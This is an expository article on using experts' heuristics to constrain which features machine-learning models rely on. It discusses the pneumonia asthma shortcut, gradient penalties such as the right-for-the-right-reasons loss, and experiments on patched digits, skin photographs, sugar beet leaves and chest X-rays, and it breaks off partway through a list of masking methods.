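# Using experts' rules of thumb to limit which features a machine-learning model relies on

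## How an expert's hunch becomes a constraint on a model

A machine-learning model learns to predict a label (a diagnosis, the species of a bird, whether a review is favourable) from examples with known labels. Training rewards the model for correct predictions, so it comes to rely on any feature that helps, whether or not an expert would accept that feature as evidence. Experts can often tell good evidence from accidental evidence without being able to write out a complete rule for the task. Researchers have tried to build this partial knowledge into training by penalising a model for using evidence an expert has ruled out, showing it which part of an image or text matters, or making it predict through concepts that experts have named. They usually hope the model will be robust, meaning that it keeps working when conditions change, but it may instead repeat the expert's oversights.

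### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists trained a range of models to estimate pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models, a program that learns if-then rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015).

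Doctors believe that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatics were less likely to die described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The records listed each patient's age, illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings at admission, and whether the patient died, but not how aggressively the hospital had treated them. A model could therefore learn only that asthmatics survived more often.

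*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes more fully how the rule came to light. The people building the models noticed it first, since it looks odd even without medical training. They raised it at the next project meeting with the doctors, who thought about it and said the pattern was probably real. The doctors mentioned intensive care, and added that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Their expertise was used more to explain the rule than to spot it. The explanation was valuable because it implied that the pattern would break down as soon as a hospital acted on it and sent asthmatics home.

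The pneumonia model predicted death, but *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes it as a model of hospital readmission. Ross's 2018 thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, quotes the original passage about death in its first chapter and repeats the readmission version in its second. The confusion probably arose because Caruana and colleagues' paper contains a second case study, on different patients, that does concern readmission within 30 days. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), which compared eight methods on the same 14,199 pneumonia patients, counted patients as dead if they died in hospital within 60 days, and as alive if they were discharged, transferred or in hospital for more than 60 days.

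The problem arises because all of those patients were inpatients. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who built the rule learner, acknowledged in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model learned from such data assumes that inpatients with very low mortality would do no worse at home. Their sample rules cover age, blood oxygen and blood pressure, so we know the asthma rule from Caruana's accounts. But the pattern is certainly in the data, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a new kind of model to the same patients.

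The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, the standard statistical method. On one dataset they reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided against using the networks on patients because they worried that nobody could inspect a network to see what it had learned besides the asthma pattern. They could have dealt with that pattern by retraining without the asthmatics, deleting the asthma column, or relabelling every asthmatic as a death to reflect the intensive care they had received. The logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but someone could correct it by changing the sign of one number in the model.

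The worry was justified. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each one. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, and an expert asked at the time to list forbidden evidence would have listed only asthma.

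### Heuristics, shortcuts and blind spots

Asthma in this model is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. It predicts survival among patients whom hospitals rushed into treatment, but would stop predicting it among patients whom a hospital turned away because of a low score. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a *distribution shift*. Unusually, using this model would itself cause the shift.

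Ordinary testing does not catch this. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, picked at random from the same hospital records, so the asthmatics in the test set had received the same prompt care as those in the training set. Relying on such patterns raises a model's accuracy on the test set, as Caruana (2022) points out in the slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how the prediction will be used. Caruana noted in 2017 that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the pattern.

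Statisticians would call the hospitals' treatment policy a confounder, something that affects both the inputs and the outcome and distorts the relation between them. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), a review, discusses the asthma case as an example of confounding. It warns that adding confounding features as inputs to the model may not fix the problem, because some of them change as a result of treatment and need different handling.

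The doctors' contribution was of a particular kind. A *tacit heuristic* is a cue or rule of thumb that an expert uses reliably but has not fully put into words. Treating an asthmatic with pneumonia as urgent comes close to being one: doctors did it as a matter of course, and it took a strange rule to make anyone spell out the consequences. A better example left only a trace in the records. The newer model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for someone who looks healthy. No column in the data holds "looks healthy", but the absent test partly stands in for it. (Only partly, since the database stored a normal result and a missing one as the same zero.)

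That habit of recording also produced an *expert blind spot*, which is predictive evidence that experts do not use or record. About 91% of the patients have a heart rate of zero in the file, apparently because whoever compiled it treated any rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute as normal and entered it as zero. Training a model on these records therefore cannot reveal whether a heart rate of 110 is more dangerous than 60 for someone with pneumonia.

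The same thing happened, more mildly, when experts divided age and the other continuous measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. They did this because some of the project's methods could not handle raw numbers. Caruana and colleagues tested their new model with and without these ranges, and its AUC was about 0.01 lower with them. That loss matters because the whole gap between logistic regression and the best model on these patients was 0.014.

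Building a heuristic into a model is riskier than building in an established law, because the heuristic may not apply where the model will be used. Conservation of energy holds for every isolated system anyone has examined, and physicists can state exactly what it requires. If a model of a pendulum predicts that the total energy will rise with nobody pushing, the model is wrong, so its designer loses nothing by making such predictions impossible. The heuristic "asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous" has known exceptions. According to the doctors, it holds for patients who do not get prompt treatment but fails for the patients in the file, and nobody had written down where it stops holding.

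### Where the knowledge goes in

Ross uses an old joke to show why an explanation can be better than more examples. A father stands on a motorway bridge pointing out sports cars to his son. The boy says he understands, then shouts "sports car" at a red Volkswagen Beetle. He would eventually get it right if he saw every car in the world, but a sentence of explanation would be quicker. In the pneumonia case, more records of the same sort would only have confirmed the asthma rule.

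The oldest way to build an expert's hunch into a model is to let the expert choose its inputs. Clinical experts on the pneumonia project picked 46 of more than 250 variables, keeping those with a known or suspected link to mortality. This is a severe constraint because the model cannot use the excluded variables at all, but the step is so routine that people seldom think of it as a constraint.

Experts can also change the training data. The project left out patients with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes and a different course. It could also have relabelled the asthmatics. The best remedy would have been records of asthmatics treated at home, but the database had none, and doctors could hardly have withheld care to create them.

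A third place to apply the constraint is the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. Penalising a model for using the wrong evidence requires measuring what evidence it uses. An *attribution map*, or saliency map, estimates how much each part of an input influenced the prediction. The simplest version is the input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. An *expert mask* marks which parts of the input an expert considers relevant or irrelevant. In text, the words an annotator marks as the reason for a label are called a *rationale*. Training that uses masks or rationales as well as labels is called *explanation-guided learning*. Ross and colleagues, for example, add a penalty when the prediction is sensitive to features that the mask marks as irrelevant. These methods assume that the attribution map is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects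 what the prediction depends on. If it is not, training may improve the map without changing the model's behaviour.

The loss can also include an *auxiliary target*, something the model must predict during training, though its final prediction need not depend on it. For example, a pneumonia model might learn to predict both death and whether the hospital will use intensive care. Learning the second task is meant to give the network a better internal description of the patient, but the network may not use that description when it estimates the risk of death.

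A model's architecture, the structure that fixes which calculations it can perform, offers a stronger guarantee. Caruana and colleagues' additive model is one example, since it has separate curves and a doctor can flatten or redraw the one for asthma. Concept bottlenecks are another example. They first predict concepts that experts have named, then predict the label from those concepts alone. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues wrote that one weakness of neural networks was the difficulty of adding medical knowledge after training. Much of the later work on losses and architectures is an attempt to get around that difficulty by adding the knowledge during training.

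Each of these choices also requires a decision about how strictly to enforce the constraint. A hard restriction, such as deleting a column or fixing its coefficient at zero, makes some behaviour impossible. A soft penalty discourages the behaviour but still lets the model use the feature if the examples support it strongly enough. The drawback of a soft penalty is that someone has to choose its strength. Ross and colleagues used one because a mask may be imprecise even when a person drew it. They also wanted a mask that could vary from one example to the next, since the corner of one photograph may be irrelevant and the corner of another may contain the thing to identify.

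Even a hard restriction, such as removing a feature, can limit a model less than it appears to. Caruana insists that removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease would not solve the pneumonia problem, and prefers to keep them in a model that people can read and edit. One possible reason, judging from the table of inputs, is that wheezing and chronic lung disease would remain after asthma was removed, and a flexible model could partly infer from them which patients have asthma.

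### A model with two features

A small calculation shows what an expert's ban costs and what it buys. Suppose that the truth is

y = x₁ + b·x₂ + noise,

where x₁, x₂ and the noise are independent of one another and each has mean 0 and variance 1. An expert forbids the use of x₂. The best the restricted model can then do is predict x₁. It misses the b·x₂ part every time, which adds b² to its average squared error, on top of the 1.0 that the noise costs any model.

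If x₂ is real evidence and b = 0.5, the ban adds 0.25 to the squared error, and more data won't reduce that. If b = 0.1, the ban adds only 0.01 and can help. A model allowed to use x₂ must estimate b from its n training examples, and the error in that estimate adds about 1/n to the squared error. The ban removes the 1/n but adds b², so it helps only when n is below 1/b², which is about 100 examples for b = 0.1.

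Now suppose x₂ is a shortcut whose coefficient flips from 0.5 to −0.5 after training. The unrestricted model still adds 0.5·x₂ when it should subtract it, so its extra error is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1.0. The restricted model doesn't use x₂, so its extra error stays at 0.25.

A soft penalty reduces the model's reliance on x₂ without banning it. In a linear model, the input gradient for x₂ is its coefficient w, so adding λ·w² to the loss is a simple case of explanation-guided learning. With plenty of data, training gives w = b/(1 + λ), where b is the coefficient without the penalty. Setting λ = 1 halves the coefficient, and a very large λ has nearly the same effect as banning x₂.

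| Extra squared error, with plenty of training data | x₂ allowed | Soft penalty, λ = 1 | x₂ forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 and stays there | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| b = 0.1 and stays there | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| b flips from 0.5 to −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |

Which column to prefer depends on how likely the flip is. Suppose b = 0.5 in training and someone estimates a one in four chance of a flip. Using x₂ freely and forbidding it then each add 0.25 to the average error, while the soft penalty adds about 0.19. If the chance is above one in four, forbidding x₂ gives a lower average error than using it freely. The strength of a penalty is therefore in effect a guess about how likely the pattern is to break, even if the person tuning it has never thought of it that way.

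Forbidding a feature also works less well when the inputs are correlated, as in the wheezing problem. Suppose a third feature, x₃, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₂. If only x₂ is forbidden, the model will put a weight of 0.4 on x₃ as a substitute. After the flip its extra error is 0.73, so the ban has prevented only about a quarter of the damage.

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove a general version of part of this. They consider all the models a training method could produce and keep only those that come close enough to satisfying the expert's constraint on average. With high probability, the error of the model that training then picks is at most

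(error of the best permitted model) + 2·(complexity of the permitted set) + (a term that shrinks as 1/√n).

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples. A tighter constraint shrinks both the set and the middle term, so the model needs fewer labelled examples. But it may also exclude every good model, which increases the first term. A law such as conservation of energy does not increase the first term because the best model satisfies it anyway, but the best model may not satisfy a heuristic.

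Imperfect constraints can still be useful. Pukdee and colleagues derived crude constraints from experts' keyword rules, like treating "delicious" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating. On two text datasets, their method beat the unconstrained alternatives at most of the training-set sizes they tried. They expect the benefit mainly when labels are scarce, which agrees with the 100-example case above. However, their theorem assumes that the training examples and future cases come from the same distribution, so it applies to the b = 0.1 row of the table but not to the flip, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they hope an expert will make a model robust.

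The first and last rows of that table look identical during training. In both, x₂ has a coefficient of 0.5, and a test set from the same source will give 0.5 again, so telling them apart requires information from elsewhere. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to get it by checking their chosen model on a second study that included outpatients. Without such a study, modelers can turn to the expert's account of why the pattern exists.

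That account of the asthma case is plausible but may be incomplete. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, of whom 139 had asthma. The patients with asthma were nine years younger on average and less severely ill when they arrived, and they died at about the same rate as the others. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, looked only at people already in intensive care, so admission to intensive care cannot by itself explain a difference between them. In that study, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The study covers sepsis rather than pneumonia, its asthma group is small, and these raw rates are not adjusted for age or for how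 early people sought help. Still, some of the lower risk may come from the patients themselves and would remain if their treatment changed. In that case the coefficient on asthma would shrink without changing sign, and an expert who forced it to be positive would introduce a new error. Before forbidding a feature, an expert would therefore need a way to tell which situation applies.

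## Digits, skin photographs and sugar beet leaves: penalising forbidden evidence

Most experiments on penalising forbidden evidence use images to which researchers have added a misleading mark, or images with a mark that plainly has nothing to do with the label. Adding the mark themselves lets researchers be sure that the pattern will break. With either kind of image, the ban is clearly right, whereas with asthma people would have to argue about it. The experiments can therefore focus on whether a penalty during training gets a neural network to stop using the mark.

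### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

The penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed needs a mask for each training example, with a 1 for every input the expert considers irrelevant and a 0 for the rest. An input here is a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel. For one example, the *right-for-the-right-reasons loss* is

−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (mⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, mⱼ is the mask's value for input xⱼ, and the θᵢ are the model's weights. With many examples, the first two terms are summed over all of them.

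The first term is the usual classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. For each forbidden input, the second term squares the rate at which the log probabilities, summed over the classes, change with that input. An unannotated example has an all-zero mask and adds nothing to this term, so an expert doesn't have to annotate all the data. The third term is an ordinary penalty on large weights, which keeps the model smooth. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

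Ross and colleagues chose not to have the loss reward large gradients on the relevant inputs, because a good model often has small gradients there. If an image is clearly a 7, brightening one pixel of the stroke hardly changes the prediction. The gradient on an irrelevant pixel should be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be on a relevant one.

In a two-class logistic model with a weight of 2 on a forbidden input, the penalty depends on p, the probability the model gives to the first class. The derivative of log p with respect to that input is 2(1 − p), and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −2p, so their sum is 2(1 − 2p). At p = 0.9 the sum is −1.6 and the squared penalty is 2.56, before multiplying by λ₁. As p approaches 1, the penalty approaches 2² = 4, which is the squared-weight penalty of the linear model in the previous section. At p = 0.5 the two derivatives cancel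 and the penalty is zero, however large the weight is.

The penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, even though the probability changes fastest there. The probability's slope is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and only 0.18 at p = 0.9. So the penalty misses undecided predictions, where a small change in the forbidden input has the most effect. Training can also lower the penalty without giving up the feature, by making the model less confident. If p drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the penalty falls from 2.56 to 0.64 with the weight still at 2. The first term of the loss limits this, since a model cannot be undecided about every example and still classify them. But if λ₁ is very large, the first term hardly counts, and Ross and colleagues found that the network then did no better than guessing.

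They also tried penalising the gradient of the predicted class's log probability alone. In the example above, at p = 0.9, the gradient is 0.2 and the penalty 0.04, so confident predictions would incur almost no penalty. The two versions performed about equally well, though the sum was slightly more stable.

Choosing λ₁ is difficult because the usual check on held-out examples favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, and report that an error of a factor of ten makes little difference. This rule of thumb does not depend on how likely the pattern is to break, which does no harm when the researchers know that it will.

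### Digits with grey patches

The standard test is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a grey patch of 4×4 pixels in a random corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images (its brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit) but was random in the test images. A small network trained and tested on the ordinary digits reached 96% test accuracy. The same network trained on the patched digits reached 99.6% on the training set but only 55% on the test set. When they used a mask to mark the patches as forbidden and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

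Other groups have repeated this with different networks. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0% with the same penalty. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, which matches what their network reached on digits without patches.

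Friedrich and colleagues also tested a method that rewards a network for large attributions on the relevant region. It worked on the digits, but on a version with pictures of clothing it reached 58.2%, no better than the 58.3% of plain training. A penalty based on the same kind of attribution map reached 78.6%, and the original gradient penalty reached 89.4%. Rewarding the right evidence does not stop a network from also using the wrong evidence, so Ross and colleagues' choice to shrink irrelevant gradients looks sensible here.

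Ross and colleagues also tried a more artificial task, which gives an idea of how many masks the method needs. They generated images of 5×5 pixels in four colours. In one class the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels at the top middle all differ, and in the other class neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. It switched to the other rule only when they masked the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every batch (the examples the network processes before each update of its weights) contained some masked images, 50 were enough. With some masks but too few for a complete switch, the network used a mixture of both rules.

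Both rules are correct in this task, so switching does not make the network more robust. The result matters because a mask could move the network from the rule it learned in ordinary training to the other.

Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs, depending on which rule they leave open. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. With only the corners masked, it did worse than with no masks until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-pixel rule is harder to learn, since the three top pixels can differ in 24 ways and the corners can match in only 4. A network may therefore need more examples when an expert forbids the easier evidence, even if the harder evidence is good.

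### Searching for other models without a mask

Experts cannot always supply a mask, so Ross and colleagues describe a way to train a range of models without one. The first is an ordinary model. For each training example, a program marks every input whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 67%, of the largest gradient for that example. These marks become the masks for a second model, which has to classify the examples using other inputs. The program then adds the second model's most influential inputs to the masks and trains a third model, and so on until accuracy drops or the attribution maps stop changing. An expert then looks through the models and picks one.

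On the coloured images, the first two models used the two rules, and the third, which was forbidden to use either, did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits, although some later models used the patches again.

This changes the expert's job from drawing masks to recognising a good model, which may suit someone who can't easily put their knowledge into words. But the procedure bans whatever features the last model used, whether they were good or bad. If the first model happens to be the sound one, its successors will be worse, and this may not show in their training accuracy. When Ross and colleagues ran the procedure on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high from one model to the next, while test accuracy was unstable.

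### Coloured patches on skin photographs

A public collection of skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contains a naturally occurring shortcut. About half of the photographs of benign lesions include a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of these photographs, of which 2,282 showed malignant lesions. A network trained on them in the usual way learns to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign, which would be dangerous if someone photographed a melanoma with a plaster next to it.

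A program, not a dermatologist, drew the masks. It divided each photograph into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed substantially from what the researchers call the "typical caucasian skin tone". The expert knowledge consists only of the judgement that patches are irrelevant and a rule for finding them. That rule could wrongly mark darker skin as a patch.

To penalise the network for relying on the patches, Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, an attribution method that scores a whole group of inputs at once. At each layer, it splits the network's values into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from everything else. At the end, the two parts add up to the network's ordinary output, and the first part is the group's score. The *contextual decomposition penalty* is the gap between this score, converted to a probability scale, and a target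 that the user sets. For the patches, the target was no contribution. Computing the score takes a single forward pass, whereas penalising an input gradient requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes more time and memory.

Penalising the gradient of each pixel can miss a network's reliance on a whole region. For example, a unit in the network might switch on when at least 50 of the 100 pixels in a corner are bright blue. If all 100 are blue, changing any one of them has no effect, so every pixel has a gradient of zero and the gradient penalty is zero too. Erasing the whole patch would still switch the unit off, and a score for the group of pixels can pick up that effect.

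Rieger and colleagues also used this difference the other way round. They gave each MNIST digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours for the test. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so they penalised only the contributions of single pixels, not those of groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. That is still poor, but no outline drawn on the image could forbid the colour without also forbidding the shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

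The gains on the skin photographs were small. Rieger and colleagues measured AUC on test photographs without patches and got 0.87 with plain training, 0.89 with the contextual decomposition penalty, and 0.88 when they left the patched photographs out of the training data. The gradient penalty gave only 0.75, but it needed so much memory that they had to use small batches and could not try many settings, so this result is weak evidence against it.

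AUC may also fail to reveal the problem, because it depends only on how the network ranks the lesions by risk. If no test photograph has a patch, a network that relies on patches will overestimate the cancer risk of every lesion by a similar amount, and their ranking will hardly change. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) used the same photographs with a smaller network and counted correct classifications in each group separately.

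| Photographs classified correctly (%) | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Average of the two groups without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.5 | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 98.9 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 67.2 |

The first row shows the shortcut clearly, as the network does far better on benign lesions with a patch than on those without. Both penalties narrowed that gap, but the penalised networks also missed many more cancers. On photographs without patches, the penalties made the network more likely to classify a lesion as benign, but no better at distinguishing benign lesions from cancers. Moving the cutoff at which the network reports cancer might have had much the same effect.

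Benign lesions with patches remained by far the easiest group. Heo and colleagues think this may be because those photographs were consistently at a smaller scale, which would make them easier to classify even if the network ignored the patch. A mask that covers only the patch does not stop the network from using scale.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried six correction methods on ISIC photographs. None raised accuracy above the 88.4% achieved by plain training, although most of the attribution maps showed less weight on the patches after correction.

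### Sugar beet leaves on agar

In the sugar beet study, attribution maps revealed the shortcut. For *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues photographed small discs cut from sugar beet leaves. Some came from healthy plants and others from plants sprayed with spores of *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot. About half of the infected discs had visible spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The 2,410 images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many wavelengths of light, including some in the near infrared. The researchers also made ordinary colour images by keeping only three of the wavelengths.

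A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. This was suspiciously high for such a difficult task, so the researchers examined its attribution maps. The network relied on the leaf for healthy discs but on the agar for infected ones, even where the spots were plainly visible. The agar around infected discs did reflect light differently, so the pattern was real, and it is biological if the fungus itself changes the agar. But sugar beet in a field does not grow on agar, so the pattern is a shortcut if the goal is to detect the disease on a farm.

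Schramowski and colleagues correct such models through what they call *explanatory interactive learning*. The model selects an example, predicts its label and displays an attribution map. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. The mark can serve as a mask for the gradient penalty, or a program can use it to make counterexamples, which are copies of the image that keep the label but replace the irrelevant part. On clothing pictures with grey patches, one counterexample per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. Counterexamples change only the data, so they work with any kind of model.

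A plant physiologist studied the maps for the leaves and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. This single judgement was enough to define a mask for every image. The researchers then retrained the network with the gradient penalty on everything outside the leaf. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer, the deepest one that still preserves position, instead of at the pixels, and chose its strength by looking at the resulting maps.

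The physiologist did not have to describe what an infected leaf looks like. Half of the infected discs had no visible spots, and even an expert could not have said what a valid explanation for those discs would be. The correction steered the network towards the leaf but let it use any evidence there, including signs that a biologist cannot see. The network mainly used wavelengths that the colour images do not contain.

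Accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on the hyperspectral images and from 89% to 87% on the colour images. With the colour images, none of the penalty strengths the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, stopped the network from using the background. Those images contain less information about the leaf, so the network had less to use in place of the background.

The test images had the same telltale agar, so the drop alone is no reason to reject the correction. The researchers had no images of leaves without agar to test for a benefit, so they replaced the background of the hyperspectral test images with a uniform average. With the average of the background areas, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With the average of whole images, the original network scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one 82%. The corrected network did clearly better, but its accuracy still fell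 by 8 to 13 points when the background changed. Either it still partly relied on the background, or the artificial images affected it in some other way.

### Repairs to the penalty

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) propose one of several improvements to the gradient penalty in *Right for Better Reasons*. They object that an input gradient treats the trained model as fixed, so they add an influence function, which describes how the model would change if a training example were slightly different. Their loss multiplies each input gradient by a simplified version of this influence and penalises the product for forbidden inputs.

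They tested it on colour images of the leaves. With random backgrounds, accuracy was 50% after plain training, 54% with the gradient penalty and 62% with their own penalty. With the leaf scrambled and the background intact, their penalty lowered accuracy from 70% to 51%. The network had therefore stopped using the background, but it had not learned much about the leaf, since 62% is not far above chance.

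In 2024, Zhang, Williams and Toni reported in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* that a forbidden mark could reappear in the deeper layers of a network trained with either the gradient or the influence penalty. They instead penalise activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each position in a convolutional layer corresponds to a region of the image, so a program can shrink the mask to the size of the layer and penalise the activations under it. This avoids computing gradients of gradients and is much faster. On one widely used network, training ran at 11.8 steps per second, compared with 12.1 without any penalty and 2.6 with the gradient penalty.

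Heo and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that a gradient describes a model only very close to each training example. The patches in Decoy MNIST, for instance, have only ten shades in the training images. A network's output could stay flat around each of these shades and rise between them, letting the network use the patch to identify the digit without penalty. Heo and colleagues prove for a simple family of models that the gradient penalty works across an input's whole range only if the model is also very smooth. Making a model that smooth can weaken its response to relevant features too.

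Their alternative is to treat the mask as a list of inputs that should be able to change without affecting the prediction. For an example x with label y and mask m, they minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m·ε), y)

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, f is the model, α sets the strength of the second term, and the maximum is over all changes ε up to a set size. In practice, a program searches for the change to the masked pixels that does the most damage, and the network learns to classify the damaged image correctly too.

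The search becomes harder as the forbidden region grows, because there are more changes to check. Heo and colleagues therefore combined it with the gradient penalty. They tried this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the misleading part fills half the image. Plain training reached 15.1%, the gradient penalty 72.5%, the worst-case search 67.6%, and the two together 96.9%. On the skin photographs, the combination correctly classified 69.6% of the benign lesions without patches and 70.4% of the malignant ones. The average of 70.0% is about two points better than plain training, so here the network did get slightly better at telling benign lesions from malignant ones.

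It is hard to say which method is best, because the comparisons give different results. The contextual decomposition penalty came first in Rieger and colleagues' own test on skin photographs, but did worse than plain training on sugar beet leaves in Heo and colleagues' tests. Friedrich and colleagues found that the influence-function method was the most accurate of six on digits and the least accurate on skin photographs. The papers use different networks, accuracy measures and settings, which seem to matter about as much as the choice of penalty.

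### Knowing what to forbid

All of these methods require someone to know the shortcut already, since the training data cannot reveal it. Zhang and colleagues avoided hand-drawn masks by training a second model on a small set of clean images, as little as 1% of the data, and masking whatever that model did not use. Someone still had to know which images were clean, and the method worked well on one set of X-rays but unevenly on another.

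Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that removing a known misleading feature from the data is simpler and more effective than using a penalty. The skin photographs give this some support, since leaving out the patched ones worked almost as well as the best penalty. Leaving out images would not have worked for the leaves, because every image had agar in it. The researchers could have blanked out the background instead, but then they would have had to do the same for every new image, whereas a network trained with a penalty can use unedited photographs.

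Tao and Shokri also argue that penalising wrong reasons need not teach a network the right ones. They trained networks on small sets of images, on tasks such as telling whether a triangle points up or down, and found that the gradient penalty rarely beat plain training. To check what the networks had learned, Tao and Shokri tested them on slices cut from the middle of triangles, which point the same way as the whole triangle. After training on 50 triangles, plain networks averaged 71% on the slices, while networks with the gradient penalty averaged 60%. Tao and Shokri's own method, which trains the network's internal features to resemble those it computes from the relevant part alone, reached 83%. But it requires someone to point to the relevant part, which may be impossible for an infected leaf with no visible spots.

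Knowing about one shortcut does not rule out others. In the sugar beet study, the infected plants had spent 48 hours in plastic bags at 100% humidity after being sprayed, while the healthy discs came from untreated plants. If the spray or the humidity changes how a leaf reflects light, the network could have used that difference, especially for infected discs without spots. The mask would not have prevented this, because the difference is in the leaf itself. A biologist checking the attribution map would have seen only that the network relied on the leaf, as it should.

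## Chest X-rays and planted shortcuts: does matching the expert's region change what the model uses?

An attribution map's *plausibility*, which is how well it agrees with what a human would mark, is different from its faithfulness to what the model uses and from the model's robustness. People who train a model with expert masks often confuse these when they conclude that the correction worked because the maps highlight the leaf or the lungs. If, for example, a network recognises digits by their grey patches and its map highlights the patches, the map is faithful but not plausible, and the network is not robust.

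In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained networks to ignore everything outside a marked region, expecting saliency maps and accuracy to improve together on shifted data. This is roughly what happened on artificial images. On chest X-rays, however, some networks became more accurate without better maps, and others had better maps but did no better than guessing.

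### Crosses, hearts and lungs

Each artificial image contains one or two crosses and a small box in a bottom corner. The network has to tell how many crosses there are. In the 500 training images, the box is on the right when there are two crosses and on the left when there is one. In the validation and test images, the positions are reversed. A network that relies on the box therefore ranks every test image wrongly and gets an AUC of 0, as the network did with plain training. The masks marked the crosses.

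For the first medical task, Viviano and colleagues mixed chest X-rays from two public collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and in the test data 90% came from the NIH, so the hospital was a shortcut. Earlier researchers had noticed networks relying on the patient's shoulder in data mixed like this, so Viviano and colleagues used a circular mask that left out the edges of the picture, rather than outlining each heart.

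The second task was to detect pneumonia. Some of the X-rays were taken from front to back and others from back to front. In training, 90% of the X-rays showing pneumonia were taken in one direction, and in the test 90% were taken in the other. Here the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using the masks:

- Training on masked images shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees anything useful there. It is then tested on whole images.
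- Activation matching adds the penalty λ·‖o(x′) − o(x)‖, where o(x) is the network's internal description of the whole image and o(x′) its description of the shuffled copy. If the two descriptions are the same, nothing outside the mask can affect the prediction.
- Adversarial matching has the same aim. A second network tries to tell from the internal description whether the image was masked, and the first network learns to prevent it.
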